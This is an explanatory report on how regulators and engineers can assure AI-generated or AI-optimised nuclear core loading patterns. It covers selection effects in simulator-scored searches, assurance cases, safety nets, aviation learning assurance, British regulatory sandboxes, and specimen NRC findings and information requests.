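Suppose that an AI writes simulator input files, and that a perfectly reliable checker (e = 0) accepts 80 per cent of them. One per cent of the accepted files contain a mistake that the written checks don't cover. If engineers would have made mistakes in 3 per cent of those files, using the AI lowers the share of all files with mistakes by 1.6 percentage points. But the checker may accept mostly easy files, in which engineers would have made mistakes only 0.5 per cent of the time. In that case, using the AI raises the share by 0.4 points. The formula holds only if engineers deal with the rejected files as well as they did before, which may not be true once they have seen the AI's failed attempt.

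The framework's weak point for an optimised design is g, which depends on how the design was chosen. The submitted pattern, with its 4 per cent allowance, passes the written check. The chance that its true factor exceeds the limit is about 1 per cent if nobody selected the pattern for its low calculated peak, but about 75 per cent if it had the lowest calculated peak of 10,000 candidates scored by the same simulator (Case B). Tan's guarantee covers only whether the check works as written, which it does in both cases.

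### The wing-spar case

Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of a 2.4-metre aluminium wing-spar segment, clamped at one end and loaded at the other. Of the job's 17 units, six used established tools, six used human judgement with AI advice, four used human adjudication and one used deterministic checking. Tan fixed the criteria, the tools and their versions before the work began, and all 17 units were ready.

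The geometry program was the unit with deterministic checking. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote it without access to the checker or to an engineer's reference version. Tan had already tested the checker on 32 cases, including deliberately damaged copies of the reference program, and it had judged all of them correctly. The AI's program passed all 23 checks at the first attempt. If three attempts had failed, an engineer would have had to write the program and put it through the same checks.

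The stress results were harder to accept. The answer from a finite-element program should change less and less as the cells in its mesh get smaller. Tan's rule allowed the stress to change by at most 5 per cent between the medium mesh and the fine one.

| Part of the spar | Medium mesh, MPa | Fine mesh, MPa | Change | Converged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 177.5 | 183.9 | 3.5% | Yes |
| Stiffener | 98.4 | 117.8 | 16.4% | No |
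| Flange | 182.6 | 246.5 | 25.9% | No |

The highest of these stresses, 246.5 MPa, was only 53 per cent of the yield strength, but the calculated stress was still rising as the mesh got finer, and the analysis didn't show where it would level off. The evaluation program so withheld a pass on all four stress criteria, leaving them to engineering judgement. The spar passed on buckling because those results had converged and the lowest buckling factor was 4.8, against a required 1.5.

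Tan had expected a misleading stress peak at the clamped end and had written a rule to exclude it, but the flange peak that caused the problem appeared at the other end, where the load entered the model. A later calculation for the middle of the flange gave 179.4 and 179.7 MPa on the two meshes, which suggests that the results depended on the mesh only at the ends. An analyst who can rewrite the rule after seeing the answer can usually find one that lets the design pass, so Tan didn't use this result to change the verdict.

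Tan claims little beyond showing that the framework can be used. The same person designed it, ran it once and made the engineering judgements. One successful program is not enough to estimate how often the AI would succeed. Tan makes no claim about time saved because there was no manual version for comparison. The study also doesn't establish that the spar is safe or would be certified. Each record covers one unit, and 17 sound records don't guarantee a sound analysis, because a program can correctly check a wrong value from an earlier step.

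### Assurance cases

An assurance case combines separate pieces of evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The writer begins with a top-level claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. At each step, the writer explains why the smaller claims or the evidence are enough. Reviewers then look for counter-arguments, called defeaters. The writer has to answer each defeater, change the claim or the design, or record the defeater in the case as an acknowledged doubt.

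Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby published a stricter version, Assurance 2.0, in 2021. Writers have to justify each step with a side-claim, a statement of why the step is valid. They also have to interpret the evidence using confirmation theory, which compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

Applied to the loading pattern in Case B, this comparison shows that rerunning the simulator adds no support, because it gives 1.58 whether or not the true factor is below the limit. A second code that is equally accurate, and whose errors are unrelated to the simulator's, would give a value below 1.65 for about 65 per cent of acceptable winners and about 25 per cent of unacceptable ones. Such a result would raise the chance that the pattern is acceptable from about 25 per cent to about 45 per cent, which is still far too low for reasonable assurance.

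AMLAS, which the University of York published in 2021, is a process for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. Its stages cover the component's scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. An applicant could use it to organise the file on the surrogate. However, AMLAS starts from safety requirements already assigned to the component, and it doesn't cover errors in the core simulator.

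A short case for the submitted pattern might have the top-level claim that the peak-power factor will stay below 1.65 throughout the cycle. Four smaller claims would support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| The operator will load the core that the applicant analysed | Core map redrawn from the input file; forecast burnup | The previous cycle may end 20 days early |
| The simulator's highest value during the cycle is 1.58 | Input and output files | The peak may fall between two calculated times |
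| The pattern is within the validated range | Comparable validation cases | The cases may match each variable but not the combination |
| The 4 per cent allowance covers the simulator's error | Comparisons with 30 measured cores | The search may have picked this pattern because of that error |

The claim about the allowance is the weakest because of the selection effect. It depends on a side-claim that the simulator's errors for the 30 measured cores are typical of its errors for this pattern. If the simulator scored the candidates, the side-claim is false. Adding another 100 measured cores designed by people would make the evidence look stronger but would not make the side-claim true.

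The applicant could then run an independent code, or change the pattern to gain margin. It could also make the weaker claim that start-up measurements will reveal a high peak in time for the operator to reduce power. The claim about the previous cycle is easier to repair, by specifying a minimum length for that cycle.

The reliability of an assurance case depends heavily on who looks for counter-arguments. The applicant writes the case and wants approval, so even a well-organised case may omit the most important objection. There is also little experience to learn from. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) found only limited examples of safety cases for AI in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and the two it cites concerned hypothetical systems.

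### When software helps to write the case

Software can now assemble parts of an assurance case. Bloomfield describes a tool, developed in a project for the US defence research agency DARPA, that builds cases from reusable theories. These are general arguments that experts can examine once and apply many times. He hopes reviewers will be able to concentrate on the theories.

He also lists reasons this might fail. A generated case may be plausible but wrong, and a field may have no suitable theories to reuse. Checking a theory may take as much understanding as checking the whole case. Reviewers who receive a finished case may also miss the discussions in which people notice something unexpected, and automation bias makes this more serious.

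Bloomfield's proposed remedy is an Understanding Basis, a separate justification that people understand enough to make a particular decision. It sets out the models and evidence they rely on, the simplifications they accept and the doubts that remain. He borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea that a simplification can be false and still be "true enough" to reason with. One example is the large blocks in a nodal simulator, which work well for ordinary cores. The Understanding Basis would have to explain why they also work for a pattern with an unusual arrangement of fresh fuel.

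An Understanding Basis would include pauses where reviewers must question the reasoning before continuing. Bloomfield suggests testing their understanding by giving them convincing but flawed output, or by taking the software away and asking them to defend the conclusion. The work is preliminary, and he hasn't yet settled how the Basis should relate to an ordinary assurance case.

### Guards, second systems and safety nets

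Sometimes nobody can produce strong evidence about a component, however well they organise what they have. For these cases, Tan credits Bloomfield and Rushby with a 2025 proposal to make the rest of the system compensate. Engineers can add a guard, a component with much stronger assurance that checks the doubtful component's output while it runs, or a diverse second system that does the same job by different means. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC similarly suggest that operators use the simplest possible technology alongside AI so that unknown failures don't cause harm.

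A design-time guard is a check that a design must pass before anybody builds it. It can take weeks, whereas a guard in a control system may have a fraction of a second to block a bad command. For the loading pattern, the guard might reject any core outside the validated range and then run the approved simulator on the remaining cores. VERA-CS could serve as the diverse second system.

More time makes a design-time guard more thorough, but an optimiser can also try thousands of designs against it and find its mistakes. The applicant should therefore keep at least one check out of the search, as Tan did by hiding the geometry checker from the AI. A design-time guard also cannot catch problems once the fuel is in the reactor, so the plant then relies on its detectors and shutdown system.

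Aviation researchers have developed a particularly strong guard called a safety net. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) applied it to simplified collision-avoidance systems that tell a pilot which way to turn, climb or descend. A lookup table gives the correct advice for each situation, but would need at least 4 gibibytes of memory, too much for current aircraft computers. A neural network can store the same advice in far less space, though it makes some mistakes.

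Before use, the researchers compared the network's advice with the table's at every point in the table. They saved the correct advice for each point where the network was wrong. In operation, the system checks this list of corrections first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

| System | Network correct | Total size, MiB |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal (turns) | 99.65% | 4.76 |
| Vertical (climbs and descents) | 97.77% | 222.83 |

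The combined system always agrees with the table at the checked points. Even a poor network would be safe by this standard, but it would need a longer list of corrections. Real aircraft also fly between those points, so the system rounds each situation to the nearest one. The guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by rounding or errors in the table itself. The systems are also much smaller than real ones, whose tables could have up to tens of thousands of times as many situations in each part.

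There are far too many possible loading patterns to check for a safety net to cover them all, but the applicant needs the right answer for only one. Recalculating the chosen pattern in the simulator, and using that value instead of the surrogate's, amounts to a safety net with a single entry. This removes the surrogate's error but keeps the simulator's, just as the aviation version keeps any errors in the table.

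### Learning assurance in European aviation

European aviation is developing a full process, called learning assurance, for systems that contain learned models. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and the matching tests going up the other. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, adds a second V for machine learning, which makes a W. Developers specify and check the data, train the model and verify it. They then convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again. At each stage they must produce evidence that they have met a list of objectives.

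One of these objectives is a numerical bound on how badly the model may do on cases it hasn't seen. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA acknowledges that the theoretical bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. A safety net can meet the objective by checking every case, but only if the list of cases is finite and fairly short.

Another gap is that current guidance doesn't explain how to derive the accuracy required of the model from the safety target for the aircraft, according to Pai (2025) in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. The paper's example is a system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a "no entry" sign. The warning may be lost at most once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai uses this target and how often an aircraft meets such signs to derive a limit of 2 in 10,000 per flight for missed detections.

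The network sees each sign in 12 successive images, so it can miss the sign in some of them and still trigger the warning. If six detections were enough and the misses were independent, the network could miss the sign in roughly one image in eight and still meet the safety target. But glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next, so the misses can't be treated as independent. The required accuracy depends on the assumption about independence as much as on the safety target.

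EASA's concept paper is not binding. Its second issue, from March 2024, covers AI that assists people or works with them. A proposed third issue, open for comment for ten weeks from June 2026, adds more autonomous systems and other techniques, including reinforcement learning.

The industry standard that would turn these ideas into an accepted way of complying is late. The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce ED-324, also known as ARP6983. In mid-2025 EUROCAE aimed to publish it by the end of the year. EUROCAE opened the draft for comment from August to mid-September, according to its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). By then SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) had moved the target to June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development, and Tan gives its status on 2 October 2026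 as a draft due on 31 December.

The standard is for learned models in aircraft systems, so a nuclear applicant could apply it only by analogy. It would help most with the surrogate, because the work on data could show how few training patterns resemble the submitted one. It would help less with a search that uses reinforcement learning. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a separate study of what the standard lacks for that technique, with a target date of June 2027.

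### The British regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets companies and regulators work through a proposed use of a technology before anyone asks for permission. ONR and the Environment Agency ran one on AI, with results published in November 2023. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) calls it the world's first in nuclear regulation.

ONR and the Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* describes a procedure for reviewing proposed uses of AI. An expert panel chose two proposals. One used AI and plant data to support claims about the condition of structures, and the other used AI to control robot arms inside a glovebox, a sealed chamber for handling radioactive material. Participants wrote a short statement of each problem, and the safety consultancy Adelard drafted a mock assurance case.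 At the first workshop, participants challenged the problem statements and the case and chose the most difficult topics, which they examined in detail at later workshops. The organisers had planned to develop the case in sequence, but decided against it because serious problems might have appeared only near the end.

Adelard's top-level claim was that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Adelard replaced this with the claim that the system meets its requirements, now and in the future, and added a side-claim that meeting them is enough. A reviewer of the loading pattern who challenged that side-claim would be asking whether the written limits protect the fuel.

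Participants concluded that it is difficult to show that an AI system is reliable and that companies should introduce such systems in phases. They also thought a company should compare AI with conventional technology before choosing AI. A company that moves a system to a new operation should assume that the old training data are no longer adequate. This advice applies directly to a surrogate trained on one type of fuel and then used for another.

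A second sandbox lasted seven months and, according to ONR (2026), covered computer vision and data classification. The Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation* had earlier named reading weld radiographs and sorting nuclear waste as possible test cases. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports that participants found no fundamental reason the proposed approaches would be incompatible with existing rules. ONR says the report is not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real application.

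A sandbox, like the Argonne–Sandia exercise and RegLab, helps people agree on what evidence to ask for. Neither British sandbox covered a tool that recommends designs, so an optimiser would be a useful subject for the next one.

### What each method would have caught

The loading pattern could fail its review, or pass when it shouldn't, for several reasons. The surrogate's value may be wrong. The search may have exploited the simulator's errors, as in Case B. The previous cycle may end early, or the pattern may break an unwritten criterion. The methods differ in which of these problems they would probably catch.

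| Method | Surrogate error | Selection effect, Case B | Early end to previous cycle | Unwritten criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan's unit records | Yes, if the simulator is the check | Only if somebody questions the check | Yes, if the record states the assumed burnup | Perhaps, in a unit left to human judgement |
| Assurance case | Yes | Yes, if somebody raises it | Probably | Only if somebody doubts the limits |
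| Guard using the approved simulator | Yes | No | Only if it varies the burnup | No |
| Independent second code | Yes | Partly | Only if it varies the burnup | No |
| Safety net | Yes | No | No | No |
| Learning assurance | Probably | No | No | No |

A sandbox isn't in the table because it takes place before there is a pattern to check. The applicant and the regulator could still have used one to agree in advance that the applicant must say which program scored the candidates.

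Each method would probably catch the surrogate's error, so an applicant gains little by using several of them for that purpose. The problem in Case B is harder to catch. Tan's records and the assurance case can help somebody notice it, but they can't measure it. A second code can measure part of it, but the applicant may see no reason to run one unless somebody has already noticed the problem. The assurance case and the second code therefore work best together, and both take little work compared with the rest of a reload. The assurance case needs a few pages and a determined critic, and the second code has to check only one pattern.

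None of the methods reliably finds a criterion that nobody wrote down. The human review that Tan keeps separate from the written checks probably has the best chance of finding one, provided the reviewer looks at the core map as well as the list of limits.

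## How the reviewer reaches and words the finding

After weighing the evidence on a loading pattern, a reviewer can accept it, accept it with conditions, approve it for a narrower use than the applicant wanted, ask for more information, or refuse it. One review may involve several of these, since a round of questions often ends in a narrower approval.

The reviewer accepts a pattern outright when it has plenty of margin and the methods are familiar. He adds a condition when the pattern is acceptable only if something stays true, such as the previous cycle ending no more than 20 days early. He narrows the approval when the evidence covers only part of the request, such as one of two fuel types. He asks for information when the answer could change his decision, and refuses when the pattern breaks a limit or the applicant can't fill a gap. In January 2022, the NRC denied Oklo's application for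 its Aurora reactor because the company had not supplied enough information, including about possible accidents, but Oklo could apply again.

Conditions mainly suit doubts about the future. If the reviewer doesn't know whether a 4 per cent allowance is large enough for this core, he needs to find out before he signs.

### How NRC staff word a finding

An older section of the NRC's review plan gives reviewers a model sentence for their finding on how a plant reviews and audits its own operations. The reviewer names the applicant's programme, states that it conforms to a particular regulatory guide and industry standard, and concludes that it "is acceptable". Anyone who disagrees can then see which requirement to look up and which evidence to challenge.

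A finding on a new calculation method is much longer. *Final Safety Evaluation Associated for EPRI Technical Report 3002018337* (James, 2023) gives the NRC staff's conclusions on data validation and reconciliation (DVR), a method that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) wanted plants to use to estimate reactor power. Like the surrogate, DVR lets a plant gain margin through calculation alone, though it isn't machine learning.

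Operators estimate reactor power largely from the flow and temperature of the feedwater. In the staff's example, the operator of a plant licensed for 3,500 megawatts, with a 2 per cent uncertainty in the power estimate, analyses accidents at 3,570 megawatts. If the operator cuts the uncertainty to 0.6 per cent, or 21 megawatts, it can ask to run the plant at 3,549 megawatts without changing that analysis. Operators usually did this by installing a better flow meter. EPRI proposed combining readings from existing instruments, using relationships such as the conservation of mass and energy.

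EPRI submitted its report in January 2021. The staff sent questions in May and December 2022 and finished their review in August 2023. They considered what could go wrong, how likely it was, what the consequences would be, and the risk that their answers were wrong. They could not quantify the likelihood, so they examined a reasonable worst case. They then worked through the mathematics, identified the key assumptions and wrote 11 conditions.

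The staff found reasonable assurance that plants could use the method, "provided all DVR conditions and limitations have been satisfied". Each condition begins "Any applicant or licensee applying the DVR method should", followed by what the plant must demonstrate, justify or do. The staff could leave these demonstrations for later because a plant that wants to raise its power must still apply for a licence amendment. But a reviewer who approves a single loading pattern may not see it again before the operator loads the fuel.

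Several of the conditions are relevant to optimised designs. The staff prohibited "model tuning", which means adding or dropping a physical relationship only because the answer then looks better. A search that scores 10,000 cores with one simulator is legitimate because it changes the core and not the model, but it favours errors that make the result look better, much as tuning does. The staff also required plants to show that their measurement errors are independent, and warned about instruments that share a manufacturer or software. A reviewer could ask whether the errors in the simulator and in the second code that checks it are also independent.

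The staff recognised that no plant could prove every assumption. One assumption is that each measurement follows a normal distribution, and a plant would have hundreds of measurements to test. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, 14 tests on normal data will more likely than not produce at least one false alarm. The staff therefore also required validation against an accurate flow meter whose readings the method had not used. A plant without such a meter can validate the method at a similar plant that has one, then predict its own flow without using its own flow measurement.

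James also distinguishes two ways to review such a model. The staff mainly treated it as physics-based, which meant checking whether each assumption matched reality. An applicant could instead present it as data-driven and rely on its record of predicting measurements, but would then need significantly more validation data. A surrogate neural network has no derivation for a reviewer to check, so an applicant that wanted to use its numbers in a safety analysis would presumably have to present it as data-driven.

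The acceptance covers only the material in EPRI's report. The staff don't intend to review that material again, but they will check that it applies to each plant. A plant that departs from it gets its own review.

### Published findings on machine learning

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted a learned model in its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025). The model, AIM-NASH, scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for a fatty liver disease. Pathologists often disagree when they score these biopsies. The developer, PathAI, trained the model on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, according to EMA.

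For most of the validation, the company used a panel's judgement as the reference. Two pathologists scored each biopsy, and a third settled any disagreement. The company then compared the tool and individual pathologists with the panel. In the final clinical validation, the tool was no worse than the individual pathologists on fibrosis and fat content, within a margin fixed beforehand. It did better on inflammation and the swelling of liver cells, the features on which pathologists vary most.

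PathAI had asked for approval of a tool that "aids the pathologist", but the agency did not accept that wording. The agreed text specifies a single central pathologist, who must accept or reject each score, and a particular model of slide scanner. The approval covers only the current "locked" version of the machine learning model. Major changes might require a new qualification, and a drug company that relies on the tool must document even minor ones when it applies to sell the drug. EMA acknowledges that it has no procedure yet for amending a qualification.

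A nuclear reviewer could likewise limit a finding to a named use, named equipment and a locked version of the tool. Similar evidence would be harder to get, because the company could test its tool on many biopsies that experts had already scored, whereas nobody can measure a new core before loading it. The agency was also judging a measuring tool rather than a design. The closest published decision on an AI-generated design is still the Chinese classification society's approval in principle of the floating foundation.

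The NRC does not appear to have published a finding that accepts, limits or refuses a reactor design proposed by machine learning. Its closest precedent for a learned method dates from 2000, when the staff accepted the general concept of on-line monitoring, in which software compares instrument readings to decide which instruments need recalibrating. EPRI's report on the subject covered pattern recognition as well as simple averaging. The staff listed 14 requirements that plants would have to address in their own licence amendments. EPRI then did further work on the uncertainty of one pattern-recognition technique, partly to answer the NRC's concerns. A later report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, *A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension*, found that no US plant had yet received such an amendment. Accepting a concept with conditions can therefore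 leave most of the difficult work undone. In August 2021 the NRC approved a different report, from the company AMS, that uses statistical analysis of instrument data.

A newer proposal openly uses machine learning. Westinghouse's *Instrument Monitoring Methods and Best Practices* (2025) compares a learned model with several kinds of averaging on four water-level instruments, one of which had begun to drift. The faulty instrument drifted towards the average of the four, so simple averaging made it look healthier. Westinghouse reports that the learned model's predictions stayed accurate, but this was one event and the company withheld many details. The NRC discussed the proposed programme with reactor owners but made no regulatory decisions (Fields, *Summary of the April 29, 2025, Closed Pre-Application Meeting*, 2025). The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2025) still described the programme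 as "conceptual" that December.

*Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reported in 2023 that nuclear plants were using AI only for work unrelated to safety, so the shortage of precedents is not surprising.

### A finding on this design, not on the next one

If a pattern passes every check but nobody can explain why the network proposed it, the reviewer may still properly conclude that the pattern meets its limits, because his evidence is about that pattern. He has no basis for concluding that the optimiser is reliable or that its next recommendation will be acceptable. He should say so in the finding, or a later applicant may cite the approval as an endorsement of the tool. He still has to consider how the search chose the pattern, since that affects how far he can trust the calculation.

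Some people will object that a tool with a long run of good recommendations should get a lighter review. Regulators already trust methods with long records, and reviewers are scarce. The NRC staff also agreed not to repeat their review of EPRI's method.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what counts as a good recommendation. If an optimiser searches with the simulator, checking a hundred of its patterns with the same simulator reveals nothing about the simulator's errors, because the search selected each pattern to pass. Measured cores are much better evidence, but they accumulate slowly. Suppose operators have loaded 20 cores chosen by one version of the optimiser, and every measured peak stayed within its allowance. The upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the failure rate would still be about 14 per cent. Lowering that bound to 5 per cent would require 59 cores without a failure.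 One reactor that refuels every two years would need 118 years to produce that many, but 20 similar reactors would need only about six.

A fleet with a good record could therefore get a smaller uncertainty allowance for optimised cores, or one approval of the search procedure that covers many reloads. This assumes that its cores are reasonably independent tests and that the owner doesn't change the optimiser in the meantime. The applicant should still calculate each new pattern with an approved code, because the calculation takes little effort and can catch an exception that a reviewer used to good results might miss.

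### What conditions can do about remaining uncertainty

The NRC can put requirements in a plant's licence or in its technical specifications, which it uses to keep the plant operating as licensed. The reviewer should know which doubt each requirement addresses and when that requirement could reveal a problem.

| Condition | Uncertainty it addresses | When it can reveal a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Locked model version | Whether the test results describe the model in use | Before loading |
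| Bounded design range | Whether the known errors apply to this kind of core | Before loading |
| Fresh review after retraining | Whether the changed model makes new errors | Before loading |
| Start-up physics tests | Whether the core behaves as calculated at the start of the cycle | After loading |
| Monitoring in operation | Whether it still does so as the fuel burns | During the cycle |

Locking a model stops the applicant from testing one model and using another, but it doesn't make the model accurate. If the finding relies on the simulator's value and the surrogate only proposed the pattern, the reviewer has little reason to require a locked surrogate or a new review after retraining. He needs both if the surrogate's numbers appear in the safety analysis. The design range matters in either case, because the simulator also has a validated range.

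According to Westinghouse, the 2011 edition of the industry standard for start-up tests calls for plants to validate key core characteristics, whereas earlier editions required specific tests. This gives the reviewer some freedom to request measurements that address doubts about an unusual pattern. However, only monitoring can detect a high peak that develops later in the cycle.

A condition that applies after loading must specify the largest acceptable difference from the prediction and what the operator will do if the difference is larger. Otherwise people will be negotiating the tolerance while an expensive reactor sits idle.

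EPRI's method shows how to write such a tolerance. Its software compares the measured feedwater flow with the calculated, or "reconciled", flow and requires that

(measured − reconciled)² ÷ max(σₘ² − σᵣ², σₘ²/10) ≤ 1

where σₘ is the uncertainty in the measured value and σᵣ the uncertainty in the reconciled one. If σₘ is 1 per cent and σᵣ is 0.6 per cent, the two flows may differ by at most √(1 − 0.36), or 0.8 per cent. The staff accepted this as one way to meet their condition on monitoring.

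Start-up tests and monitoring reduce the harm from an error that the reviewer thinks unlikely, but they aren't a good reason to approve a core that he expects to exceed its limit.

### Specimen finding for the surrogate search

In Case A, a surrogate scores the candidates. The approved simulator gives about 1.61 for the original winner, or 1.67 with the allowance, so that pattern fails. Suppose the applicant accepts a shorter cycle, which lowers the peaks generally, and runs the search again. The surrogate gives 1.50 for the new winner and the simulator gives 1.53. The reviewer could write:

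> General Design Criterion 10 requires the core to have appropriate margin, so that the fuel stays within its design limits in normal operation and expected disturbances. For this core, the peak-power factor must stay below 1.65 throughout the cycle. The applicant used a surrogate model to select this pattern from 10,000 candidates, then analysed it with its approved core simulator, within the simulator's validated range, and calculated a highest peak-power factor of 1.53. It added 4 per cent for the simulator's ordinary error and 2.5 per cent because the surrogate was trained on the simulator's results, so the search may have favoured patterns whose peaks the simulator underestimates. The result is 1.629, or 1.640 if the previous cycle ends 20 days early. The staff's own PARCS calculation, which was not used in the search, gave 1.55, or 1.612 with a 4 per cent allowance. The staff find reasonable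 assurance that this pattern meets the limit on peak power, provided that the operator: (1) loads the pattern as analysed, after a previous cycle that ends no more than 20 days early; (2) records its predictions before start-up, compares them with measurements at low power, and does not raise power until it has resolved any difference larger than the stated tolerance; and (3) measures the power distribution at the stated intervals and reduces power if the peak, including measurement uncertainty, reaches 1.65. The staff did not review the surrogate model, and make no finding on it or on any other pattern it proposes.

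The 2.5 per cent is the inherited error calculated earlier for this kind of search. In a real review, the applicant would have to justify that figure. The reviewer should also ask how many patterns failed in the simulator before this one passed, since a long run of failures would turn Case A into Case B.

### Specimen request for the direct simulator search

In Case B, the simulator itself scored the candidates, and the applicant submits the original pattern. The reviewer isn't ready to accept it or refuse it, so he writes a request:

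> The applicant reports a peak-power factor of 1.58, or 1.643 with a 4 per cent allowance, against the limit of 1.65. The staff's PARCS calculation gave 1.60, or 1.664 with the same allowance, which is above the limit. The staff cannot yet find reasonable assurance that the pattern meets the limit. The applicant used the same core simulator to score 10,000 candidates and to calculate the reported value, so the search may have selected this pattern partly because the simulator underestimates its peak. The applicant based its allowance on 30 measured cores, none of which came from a search of this size. To allow the staff to complete the review under General Design Criterion 10, the applicant should (1) state how many candidates it scored, including those in abandoned runs, and provide the distribution of their calculated peaks; (2) estimate how much the simulator's error varies between candidates,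 and how far selection increases the expected underestimate for this pattern; (3) calculate the peak throughout the cycle with an independent code that it did not use in the search, and explain any difference from the simulator and PARCS results; and (4) justify an uncertainty allowance for a pattern selected in this way, or submit a pattern with more margin.

None of the four items requires the optimiser's code or the reasoning behind its choice. If the applicant kept its records, it should be able to answer the first item in an afternoon.

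A good answer to the second item might not be enough. With the 8.7 per cent allowance worked out earlier for patterns chosen by this kind of search, the calculated factor would have to be 1.518 or lower. The applicant will therefore probably have to submit a different pattern. If the applicant insists on this one without better evidence, the reviewer should refuse it.
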